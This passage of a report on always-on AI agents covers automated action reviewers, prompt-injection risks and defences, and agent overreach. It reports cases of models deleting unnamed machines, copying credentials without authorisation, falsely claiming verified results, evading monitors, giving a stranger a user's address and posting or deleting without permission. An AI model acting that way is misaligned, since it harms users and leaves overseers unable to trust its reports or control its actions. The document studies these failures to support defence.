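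Anthropic had found a similar weakness in March. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but interpreted the user's words as permission for more than the user had asked. For example, it treated a request for Claude to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

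A more capable reviewer may not solve this either. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risks and what the user wanted. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, however, a stronger model missed 82 of 84 forbidden actions in Codex, compared with 77 for the weaker model. In Claude Code, a stronger model missed one of 24, but only because it refused to answer when asked to reason about the actions, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. Claude Code therefore blocked a great many permitted actions too.

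Giving reviewers more information did help once the researchers had stated the limits. A reviewer checking whether an agent may cancel job 4172, for example, needs information about who owns it, which may appear only in an earlier tool result. In a common test procedure with ten model settings, reviewers given the limits but no tool results missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations, while those also given the results missed 4%. Withholding tool results, as Claude Code does, therefore protects the classifier from hostile text but leaves it unable to check some actions.

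Codex's reviewer had a different weakness. It rates separately how clearly the user authorised an action and how much harm the action could do. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, mostly because they seemed small or reversible. A reviewer that works this way is better at preventing damage than at keeping an agent to its instructions.

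These tests also show when a user's involvement helps. In the August study, the classifier did far better than the testers, who had no special knowledge of the dangerous commands. But when a request is ambiguous, the user may be the only one who knows whose files the agent may delete. The user can specify this before the work starts, without waiting for a prompt. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the limits included in the request, none of the agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs, and Codex completed 99% of the tasks correctly, up from 34%.

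Real users are unlikely to do as well. The researchers took the limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct, whereas a user may not think of the colleague's files until they are gone. The agent or the reviewer could ask the user when the limits are unclear, but Yang and colleagues did not measure how many extra prompts the user would get.

### What automated review cannot guarantee

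OpenAI warns that "Auto-review should not be treated as a guarantee of security." Trębacz and colleagues report that people and AI systems trying to defeat the reviewer sometimes misled it into approving commands. They are fixing the cases they found, but they do not expect this kind of system ever to give firm guarantees. Unlike a sandbox with no network access, which blocks every connection, a reviewer will block only most of the bad ones.

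OpenAI also warns against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that is deliberately hiding its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed. OpenAI recommends other monitoring for this, including checks on the model's written reasoning.

Whether automated review makes someone safer also depends on how carefully they checked actions before. Anthropic described the March version as a substantial improvement for people who had switched off the prompts, but arguably worse for those who examined every action carefully. Few people seem to be that careful, judging by the August study. But a programmer about to change a live payment system may well check that one command carefully, and Anthropic still advises users to review such high-stakes changes themselves.

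Users can keep some decisions for themselves and leave the rest to the reviewer. In auto mode, an "ask" rule for "git push", the command that sends code to a shared repository, makes Claude Code prompt the user before each push, even if the reviewing classifier would have allowed it. Anthropic notes that the rule applies only to commands that begin with exactly those words. If Claude puts an option in the middle of the command, as in "git -C folder push", the classifier decides and the user gets no prompt.

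## Limiting the harm from instructions hidden in messages and web pages

In prompt injection, an agent obeys instructions hidden in an email, web page or file. The risk remains even when a user carefully chooses the agent's accounts, rules and reviewer, because the user can't control what strangers write to it.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a fairly harmless example. A user asks an AI to find apartments that meet certain criteria, and one advertiser has added instructions to a listing for any AI reading it to pick that apartment, whatever the user prefers. If the trick works, the user gets a worse recommendation and probably never learns why.

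### Why a model can mistake content for commands

The model receives the company's instructions, the user's request and the apartment listing as one stretch of text. The harness labels the parts, and companies train their models to give some parts priority over others, a ranking OpenAI calls an instruction hierarchy. But the model learns this ranking from examples, so it can still misjudge unfamiliar cases.

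Older kinds of software can keep instructions and data apart. If a customer types a command into the "name" field of a well-built order form, the database stores it as an odd name and never runs it, because the programmer has marked that field as data. A language model has no equivalent marking, and it interprets a listing it reads in the same way as its user's request.

Training a model to ignore every instruction it finds in content is not a good solution, because users often want the agent to follow such instructions. For example, a shop may tell customers on its returns page to print a label, or a colleague may ask by email for a document by Friday. The agent has to judge which instructions its user would want it to follow, and a clever attacker writes instructions that resemble those. Lang (2026) reports that OpenAI now treats the problem less as filtering bad input and more as social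 engineering, the tricks con artists use on employees.

### Why always-on agents are more exposed

To steal data this way, an attacker needs an agent that reads text the attacker can write, has access to something private and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A chatbot summarising a public web page usually lacks at least one of these. A personal agent connected to email has all three, since strangers can send messages to the inbox, the inbox contains private messages, and the agent can reply.

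The attacker also doesn't have to wait for the user to act. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers steal data without any interaction from the user. An agent that checks mail at night gives an attacker a similar opportunity, and the user may not see the message until morning, if at all.

In a more serious example from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to respond to the emails that came in overnight. One of them misleads the agent into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. OpenAI advises people to give specific instructions, because a request such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" leaves more room for hidden text to steer the model. This advice is hard to follow with an always-on agent, whose standing job is often about that broad. Restricting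 a Dot's unrequested research to read-only tools helps, but it doesn't cover work the user asked for.

### Measured rates

OpenAI launched Dots on its GPT-6 Astra model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and 99.79% of indirect attacks, which arrive in third-party content. A personal agent's owner has little reason to attack it, so the 0.21% of indirect attacks that succeeded matter more here.

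| Model | Attacks used in the test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect attacks, each attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks, each attempt | 2.87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks, each attempt | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's, at least one success in 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's, at least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
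| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | 0% |

Cross reports the figure for GPT-6 Sol, and The Decoder reports those for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. Gray Swan is a security company that tests models for several developers. OpenAI and Anthropic may have used different selections of Gray Swan's attacks, so 2.0% and 8.5% are only roughly comparable.

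One company's models can differ widely in how well they resist indirect attacks. GPT-6 Sol let through nearly 14 times as many as GPT-6 Astra, although both resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported in August a similar gap between direct and indirect attacks for GPT-5.6 Sol, with about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeding. A company that advertises only its direct-attack rate leaves out most of the danger to agents.

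Newer models are not always more resistant to prompt injection. On an older OpenAI test of attacks through connectors, GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking, according to VentureBeat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that a user writes to get forbidden help. Jailbreaks are different from prompt injection, but this decline is a reason not to assume that an update has made an agent safer.

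The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one to record successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, every other known benchmark that tested the model recorded no successful attacks, and a result of zero may partly reflect which attacks the testers thought of.

### How Dots did

OpenAI also tested Dots directly by sending a Dot 500 simulated emails in each of 100 runs. In each run, 166 of the emails were attacks that tried to make the Dot disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In a second test, an automated attacker used the Dot's earlier responses to refine one email at a time, and failed in all 2,638 attempts.

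At the 0.21% rate from the general test, about 35 of the 16,600 emails would have worked, so it is a good result that none did. But it is weaker evidence than 16,600 separate trials would give, because all the emails within a run went to the same Dot. With no success in 100 runs, the true chance of at least one success per run could still be as high as about 3%. The attacker was also a version of GPT-Red, the automated attacker OpenAI uses to train its models to resist injection.

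Human testers impersonating colleagues and online services found more problems. Dots resisted hidden instructions and malicious attachments, but the early tests showed that they needed to be more careful about disclosing sensitive information and about when to ask the user. OpenAI tightened the confirmation policy, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It released Dots while still working on some known vulnerabilities, reasoning that these attacks usually took a lot of preparation and worked only with very permissive instructions or advanced techniques. However, very permissive instructions are not rare among people who want an agent to work without interrupting them.

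### How a small rate adds up

An attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | 25% | 95% | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 32% | 98% | almost 100% |

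Against GPT-6 Astra, an attacker would have an even chance after about 330 attempts, which is not many for someone who sends email automatically.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one reveals nothing about the next, but this is often false. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt against the model in a graphical interface, without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 79% after eight attempts and virtually 100% after 200, but the measured figure after 200 was 78.6%. Some situations are probably much harder to attack than others, so an approach that has failed fifty times in one of them will usually fail again. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

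The formula can also underestimate the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better on the tenth attempt than on the first. Many people's agents run on the same model, so a message that works on one may well work on others. An attacker could refine a message against their own agent, then send it once to each of a million strangers. An average success rate of 0.21% could include a few messages that nearly always work.

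### Training and filters

OpenAI rewards a model called GPT-Red for finding text that makes other models break their instructions, and trains its public models against these attacks. It keeps GPT-Red itself separate from its products. The attacks also work outside simulations. TechRepublic reports that GPT-Red got Vendy, an AI agent running a vending machine in an OpenAI office, to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

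Such training probably accounts for much of the improvement from 3.77% to 0.21%. It may protect less well against attacks from other sources. If the 0.21% rate held for every attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's attacks reached 8.5% against the same model with safeguards on, though the tasks also differed.

Filters look for injected instructions or block suspicious actions, and can make more difference than training. In a browser, 31.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. Another product using the same model without those filters could therefore be far easier to attack. Filters are less effective against repeated attempts. For Opus 4.6, they reduced the success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. Automated reviewers such as Auto-review, whose catch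 rates are given in the previous section, are another such layer.

Better training and filters make successful attacks rarer but don't limit the damage each one can do. An agent that obeys one hostile email in a thousand can still send the attacker every bank statement in the mailbox.

### Removing one part of the combination

Software can limit the damage by withholding one of the three things that data theft requires. Hidden text, however persuasive, can't make an agent disclose data the agent doesn't have or send data through a closed channel.

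An agent often doesn't need private data. For example, OpenAI's Atlas browser has a logged-out mode, which OpenAI recommends for tasks such as holiday research. In that mode, a hostile page could still mislead the agent about a hotel, but it couldn't reach the user's accounts.

Keeping out untrusted content is harder, because the agent's job is often to read other people's messages. A user could limit the agent to mail from known contacts. This would stop most strangers, but not someone who had taken over a contact's account.

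Splitting the work between two agents might preserve more usefulness. One could browse the web without access to any account, while the other handled the calendar without web access. But if the browsing agent writes notes for the other, a hostile page could get its instructions into those notes. The split is safe only if software restricts what passes between them, for example to a date and a price.

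Closing the outgoing channels means more than blocking email, because web addresses, like search queries, can carry private information out.

ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode blocks the outgoing network requests an attacker would need to collect stolen data (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*). Hidden instructions can still reach the model and may fool it, but the model can't override the block because fixed controls outside the model enforce it. OpenAI first offered the mode to enterprise customers in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in early June.

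Lockdown Mode turns off live access to connectors and any action that changes something in an outside service, so ChatGPT's shopping agents and its Finances tool don't work. A Dot under the same restrictions could not have sent the forgotten invoice or ordered dinner for the user who was working late. OpenAI recommends the mode to people and organisations that handle sensitive data, not to the general public. It makes sense for someone analysing confidential files, but it removes most of the reasons to have an always-on agent.

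Blocking outgoing data doesn't prevent every harm, either. An agent that can't send anything can still recommend the wrong apartment, or delete files if it has permission. To stop hostile text from causing a deletion, the software would have to withhold the delete tool while the agent was handling that text.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

In another group of designs, the agent keeps its tools but plans how to use them before it reads any untrusted content. One model sees only the user's request and writes the plan. A second model, with no tools, reads the untrusted content and extracts the values the plan calls for. Ordinary software then carries out the plan without adding steps. CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, works roughly this way. It also tracks where each piece of data came from, so that software can check whether the data may be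 sent to a particular recipient.

Such a design would have helped the user whose agent sent raw invoice rows to an outside auditor. The plan would have been to read the total from each invoice, add the totals and send the result to the auditor. The hidden instructions in the vendor's note could not have added a step to copy the raw rows, because the software would already have set the steps. Plan Mode in Claude Code does not guarantee this, because the agent can still change course after the user approves its plan.

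The vendor could still have put a false total on its invoice, since the content supplies values even though it can't change the plan's steps. Taking a recipient's address or a bank account number from untrusted text would be more dangerous, so the plan should get those from the user's request or address book.

These designs are hardest to apply to the open-ended work that always-on agents do. "Send the auditor the total" is easy to plan in advance, but "deal with whatever comes in tonight" is not, because the right steps depend on what the messages contain. A user could allow a few fixed plans, such as sorting each message into a folder, saving a draft reply or adding a proposed meeting to a list. The agent could then work safely overnight, but the user would have to send the replies in the morning.

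### What approval adds when the request looks ordinary

OpenAI tells users that when an agent asks for confirmation, they should check carefully that the action looks right and that the information is appropriate to share. This works best when the attack would have an obvious effect. Most people would stop an agent from sending their bank statements to an unknown address.

A skilled attacker avoids giving the user such a clear sign. Lang describes a malicious email that the security company Radware reported to OpenAI. The email looked like routine corporate correspondence. If an email like that leads to an equally routine approval prompt, the user has no reason to refuse. Approval also adds almost no protection in the case of the apartment listing, because the user would agree to book a viewing without being able to see that a better apartment is missing from the list.

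Hurried approvals might add little protection. As a rough calculation, suppose 0.21% of attacks lead the agent to propose something harmful, and users block 13.6% of those proposals, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught clearly dangerous commands. The share of attacks that succeed would fall only to 0.18%. Users may be more careful with their own money, but attackers would also try to make the requests look normal.

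Approval is more useful when the user knows something the agent can't find in its messages. If an email from a supplier gives new bank details, the user can call the supplier on a number they already have. In the traces OpenAI inspected from its Dots test, the agents commonly flagged suspicious requests, held back the risky action and notified or asked the user. Unlike a bare request to approve a payment, a prompt that explains the suspicion gives the user a reason to call the supplier.

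OpenAI's Watch Mode in Atlas pauses the agent on sensitive sites if the user leaves the tab. This requires the user to be present but doesn't ensure that they understand what they see, and it isn't practical for an agent meant to work while its user sleeps.

TechRepublic recommends requiring approval for payments, data exports and destructive operations, and using software to check every action against what the user is authorised to do. When a prompt looks ordinary, the software check is more useful because it doesn't depend on the user noticing anything.

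### Whether the problem can be solved

In November 2025, OpenAI called prompt injection an open research problem and compared it to web scams, which people have learned to manage but not eliminate. It said attackers had not yet widely adopted the technique. A month later, it acknowledged that the problem might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

Willison responds that companies should then stop relying on the model to recognise attacks and cut off the attacker's means of getting data out. He welcomed Lockdown Mode for that reason, writing "This looks really good to me". But Mascellino reports that he also concluded that if people with sensitive data need a special mode, ChatGPT's normal settings presumably can't stop a determined attempt to steal data. Most users keep the normal settings, and an always-on agent needs many of the functions that Lockdown Mode turns off.

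Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 are the best evidence for a more hopeful view. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder suggested that the model might have solved prompt injection in browsers. But with a test of that size, the true success rate of attacks could still be about 2%, and some of Gray Swan's attacks on the same model, which were not limited to browsers, succeeded.

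## Recognising when an agent has exceeded its instructions

An agent that exceeds its instructions can do harm even when no attacker is involved. This is hard to recognise because the agent is working on the user's task, with access the user gave it, and often completes the task.

Having permission for an action doesn't mean the user authorised it. If a user lets an agent delete files in a folder and asks it to remove the duplicates, the software permits it to delete everything there, but the user has authorised it to delete only the duplicates. Overreach takes several forms, which leave different traces:

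| Form | What the agent does | What may give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | Does what the user asked, but to something else | A name in the log that is not in the request |
| Unrequested step | Takes an extra action, often to get past a problem | A failed job that works again with no clear reason |
| Uncleared disclosure | Gives someone information the user had not agreed to share | Personal details in a message to an outsider |
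| Misreporting | Gives a false account of its work | A claimed result with no output behind it |

Misreporting belongs here because no user authorises it. A false report deletes nothing itself, but it can hide any of the other ways an agent exceeds its instructions.

### Virtual machines the user had not named

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in the company's offices in which a user authorised the GPT-5.6 Sol model to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on shared hardware), labelled 1, 2 and 3 in the card. Sol looked for those names in one part of the system and did not find them. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed worktrees, the folders that hold a programmer's work in progress. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 may have been lost, and it stopped after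 the user objected.

Sol evidently had access to machines the user hadn't mentioned, so the software didn't block it. But the user had authorised it to act only on the three named machines, and that permission didn't extend to others when those names were missing.

An approval prompt might not have helped much. The user expected Sol to delete three machines, and a prompt about deleting three machines would have looked right to anyone who didn't compare the names. Software can compare names reliably, so credentials that worked only on machines 1, 2 and 3 would have protected the others without anyone having to check.

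### When overreach looks like success

In another session at OpenAI, a user asked Sol to keep a data-processing job running. When the job could not read its files in the cloud, Sol searched hidden stores of credentials on the local computer, copied a file of access tokens and two other files to the machine running the job, and restarted the job. The user had not authorised Sol to look for credentials or move them between machines.

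A user who checked only whether the job was running would have found nothing wrong, even though the credentials were on a second machine, where other people or programs might be able to use them. An OpenAI model that monitors employees' sessions flagged this one. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it extended similar monitoring to all outside use of that model with tools, so it may detect overreach that the user never notices. The simplest way to prevent this case would have been to keep the credentials where the agent could not read them.

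Sol also updated an internal research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. When someone challenged the claim, Sol found that the script assigned the known answer and that the calculation described in the draft had never produced it. A reader who compared the draft with the script's output would have seen the right number in both, and could have discovered the problem only by reading the script or running the calculation independently.

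How often Sol misreports its work depends on the kind of work. OpenAI found that in simulated ChatGPT conversations, Sol falsely claimed to have completed work about 30% less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. A model can therefore make fewer false claims in short conversations and still invent results in long coding sessions, which are closer to an always-on agent's work.

### A buyer outside the house

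The best-known case of overreach by a personal agent involves Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Robb listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September and, as an experiment, let the agent Muse handle the sale. Within a day, Muse had accepted an offer, given the buyer Robb's home address when he asked for it and arranged a pickup. The buyer turned up late at night while Robb was out, and Muse sent the buyer the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account.

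Robb found out only after the buyer had arrived. The two later made amends, and Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong.

What Robb had allowed is less clear. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported on 28 September that Meta was investigating, and that Muse might have exceeded its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had. Someone selling a keyboard for local pickup has to tell the buyer where to come, so an agent might reasonably treat giving the address as part of the job. But a seller would normally choose when to give it out, and would want to know that someone was coming. The message is harder to excuse, because it was false and Robb had no reason to want it sent.

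According to Axios, users can limit Muse's permissions to a particular task, service, transaction or period. Meta designed the agent to ask before more sensitive actions but to carry out lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised. A prompt asking whether to give this buyer the address and invite him over tonight would probably have prevented the visit. Robb would have needed no expertise to answer it, unlike a programmer asked to approve an obscure command. He could also have told Muse to arrange pickups only in public places, although Muse might not have followed an instruction typed into the chat.

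### Deleted files and an unrequested reply

According to Axios, Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted on X that an OpenClaw agent had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. Yan seems to describe the same incident, in which an agent ignored a safety researcher's instruction to confirm first, but in that account it deleted messages, not files. The researcher noticed while the deletions were under way, sooner than most users of an always-on agent would, but the agent continued even when she told it to stop. A delete tool that required her confirmation would have prevented the deletions even if the model ignored her instructions.

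eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes complaints from developers outside OpenAI that its coding agent had deleted their data. One of them, Shumer, acknowledged using Codex's full-access mode, which removes the usual boundaries. He later said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had contacted him and offered help. These users' accounts are weaker evidence than the cases OpenAI documented itself, but they describe much the same behaviour. A sandbox would have confined any deletion to the folder the user had chosen.

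An unrequested post can cause serious harm, as an unrequested deletion can. IT Pro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which draws on reporting by The Information, describes how an engineer posted a technical question on an internal Meta forum and a colleague asked an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted a reply without permission, and its advice was flawed. When the engineer followed the advice, unauthorised employees gained access to large amounts of sensitive data, and Meta began a security review.

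The colleague had asked only for an analysis, which nobody else needed to see. If the agent had been able to save its reply only as a draft, the colleague might have spotted the mistake, or at least decided whether to post the reply. The engineer could also have checked the advice before acting on it. The error was an ordinary one, but other people relied on it because the agent replied in public.

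### Why the agent's explanation is not enough

A user who suspects overreach often asks the agent what it did, but the answer may be invented. In September 2026, the journalist Jason Aten said that Muse had read his private messages without permission, which Meta disputed. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tried to reproduce the behaviour with his own Mac app. The operating system blocked the app from reading the message database because he had not granted it Full Disk Access. When he tried to reach the database through another program, the system displayed a permission request that a user would have noticed.

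Reece concluded that Muse probably hadn't read the messages without permission, although Muse had told Aten that it learned of them by reading his notifications. Reece judged this explanation clearly made up. An agent's admission that it exceeded its instructions may therefore be false, as may a denial. Reece also points out that it is hard to work out afterwards what happened. Ordinary software can log each file the agent opens and each message it sends, and that log is better evidence than the agent's recollection.

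The most useful check is often to compare the names in that log with the names in the request. This would have exposed the substituted machines, and it doesn't require the user to understand every command. It works less well when the request contains no names, as with "keep the pipeline running" or "sell my keyboard". In that case, it makes sense to look for new recipients, credentials the user didn't supply and problems that disappeared without explanation.

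### Why an agent may treat a limit as an obstacle

OpenAI attributes Sol's overreach to overeagerness to finish tasks and an overly permissive reading of instructions. Sol tended to treat any action as allowed unless the user had explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it.

Training could encourage both habits. Coding models learn partly by attempting tasks and being rewarded for success. When a required file is missing, a model that reports the problem and stops may receive no reward, while one that finds a substitute may receive the full reward if the test checks only the final result. After many such tasks, the model becomes more persistent. But it may not have learned to distinguish faults the user wants fixed from boundaries the user wants respected, because both can appear as just an error message.

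OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence accounts for part of the increase in overreach since GPT-5.5, especially at the highest levels of reasoning effort, which its employees often use. It also observed that overreach can be more pronounced when the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, emphasises persistence. This is probably the best public evidence for OpenAI's explanation, because instructions can be changed without changing the model, although it does not come from a controlled experiment. Overreach is a particular concern in Codex's persistent mode, whose instructions tell the agent to keep looking for useful work.

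Other changes may have contributed. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to keep them from overwriting users' work, but it trained GPT-5.6 to work without those instructions. In a test where users' changes got in the agent's way, Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at leaving them alone, though it matched GPT-5.5 when the score also counted completing the task. OpenAI also tests for the opposite fault, in which an agent avoids work by asking for unnecessary confirmation. There are good reasons to discourage this, including approval fatigue, but a model that learns to ask less often may also fail to ask when it should, such as when three machines are missing.

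Overreach does not have to increase as models become more capable. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of its employees' Codex tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI had changed Astra's training data and how it graded the model during training. Astra was also less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in tests that imitated browsing and office work.

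Some of the reduction in flags may be because overreach has become harder to detect. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had a model judge the agent's written reasoning to identify misaligned behaviour. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to try. But the browsing and office tests suggest that at least part of the improvement is real. OpenAI later added a caution to the card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

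### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The improvement did not carry over to the next model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected it to handle tasks without human help much better than GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and attempted actions beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) also reported that the model exceeded the scope of its tasks.

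This fits the explanation based on persistence, since the model was meant to work longer without help, and OpenAI's safety chief said it had become more persistent. Overreach combined with deception is worse than either alone, because users often depend on the agent's report to learn that it has gone too far. Someone who received a false report from an agent that had worked all night might see no reason to open the log.

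OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on "blocker deception", which suggests that the company now checks specifically whether a model is honest when something prevents it from finishing a task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published a day later, lists alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use among its safeguards. Such tests can protect people who never read an approval prompt, provided the company is willing to withhold a model that fails them.

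### Failing the task instead

In its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, Microsoft proposes a stricter rule that a model must fail a task rather than work around a restriction. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

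Under this rule, Sol should have left the data-processing job broken and reported that it lacked access. But the rule might not have saved the virtual machines. Nobody had told Sol to leave machines 5, 6 and 7 alone, so a model that treats anything not prohibited as allowed would have had no restriction to work around. The rule covers such cases only if the model also treats the limits of the request as restrictions, and it works only if the model obeys it.

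An agent that stops at every missing file may also get little done overnight. Users can make this less likely by saying beforehand which substitutes, if any, are acceptable. An instruction such as "If you can't find these machines, leave everything else alone and tell me" takes a few seconds to write. The agent can then move on to another task while it waits for an answer.

### What a low rate means over thousands of actions

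OpenAI says the absolute rate of misaligned behaviour by Sol remains low and most of it is minor, such as overstating confidence. The company grades severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, disabling a monitoring system or uploading personal data to an unapproved service. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has not observed any by Sol.

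To compare Sol with GPT-5.5, OpenAI took unfinished sessions from its employees' coding work and had each model produce the next turn, while another model simulated the responses of the files and tools. Sol took level 3 actions more often. The simulation was fairly realistic. When a model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. OpenAI saw increases of a similar size when it monitored real use inside the company.

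That method measures the risk in a single turn, but an always-on agent may take thousands of actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, each with the same small chance of serious overreach. The formula for repeated attacks in the previous section then gives the chance of at least one incident (the rates are invented):

| Rate of serious overreach | In a day | In 30 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
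| 1 in 10,000 actions | 10% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 actions | 1% | 26% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 actions | 0.1% | 3% | 31% |

At one in 100,000, the user can expect three to four incidents a year. An automated reviewer that stopped 83% of them, as Anthropic's did with real overreach in its March test, would reduce that to about one every 19 months. Halving the rate would double the time between incidents, but a user who gave the better model twice as much work would lose that benefit.

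For a developer with a million users, each running such an agent, even a rate of one in a million would produce 1,000 incidents a day. The developer could truthfully describe the rate as very low while the press kept reporting new cases.

The risk of overreach varies by task. Sol overreached when names were missing or a job lacked access, so incidents are probably most common in tasks where the agent meets an obstacle. An agent that sorts newsletters may run for years without a serious incident, while one that cleans up servers will meet such obstacles far more often and has the tools to do lasting damage.

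## Following, stopping and undoing work done while the user is away

Agents will sometimes overreach while the user is asleep. How much damage this does depends on whether the user finds out in time, can stop the agent and can reverse what it did. Because a sleeping user can't watch the agent work, limits set in advance and a review afterwards matter more.

| | Dots | Muse | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
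| Record | An Activity view with the steps of each task | Unclear how much users can inspect | A log of prompts, approval decisions, tool results and network connections |
| Notices | Asks before a payment or booking | Contacts the user when something changes or it needs approval | Asks for approval; Auto-review halts the agent after repeated refusals |
| Stop | The user can pause it at any time | Closing the app doesn't stop it; users can limit permissions to a set period | The user can interrupt a task |
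| Undo | Depends on the outside service | Depends on the outside service | Earlier versions of files, if someone saved them |

### What the activity record shows

Codex has the most detailed record of the three. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that ordinary security logs show that a program started or a file changed, but not why the agent did it or what the user wanted. Codex can therefore also export the user's prompts and each approval decision, so someone who finds a folder missing can trace the deletion to a request.

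This record is mainly for companies with security staff. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists the data that OpenAI may store for agents that organisations set up in ChatGPT, including schedules, messages the agent wrote, files it made and metadata about its use of connectors. The metadata might show that an agent searched a mailbox at 2.14 a.m. but not what it found.

Dot users have simpler tools. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found a Recent Activity list in October, but all his exchanges with the Dot were in one long thread that he couldn't search, so he had to scroll back to find earlier results. The newer Activity view lets users see what the Dot did overnight. To find out whether it has ever given anyone their address, they would have to search every task and account by content.

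A useful log entry names the account, the exact item or recipient, any words the agent sent, and the request or message that led to the action. It also shows whether the user, a standing rule or an automated reviewer allowed the action. Entries should be understandable without expertise, as in "Sent home address to keyboard buyer". Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should write them and keep them where the agent can't change them, because agents sometimes misreport their work.

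### Notices that arrive in time

Muse was selling a keyboard for the Toronto man, who learned what it had arranged only after the buyer reached his house. If Muse had notified him when it gave out his address, he could have cancelled the visit, although the buyer would still have had the address.

If the model decides what to report, it will leave out mistakes it hasn't detected. Software can instead send a notice after particular events, such as a payment, a message to a new recipient or the deletion of more than ten files. The notice also has to stand out. Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026, and people there can use it through an app or a WhatsApp chat, according to KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch* (2026). An urgent warning in WhatsApp may arrive among dozens of family messages on a phone silenced for the night.

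Interruptions that are rare in each task can still be frequent overall. Cursor, which makes a coding tool with an automated reviewer, reports that about 7% of chats in its automatic mode interrupt the user at least once. The reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it checks, but it first explains the block to the agent, which can often find a safer way without involving the user. If an always-on agent carried out ten tasks a night, each with a 7% chance of an interruption, it would disturb its user on about half of nights, and most people would soon turn the notices off.

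### What a stop has to cover

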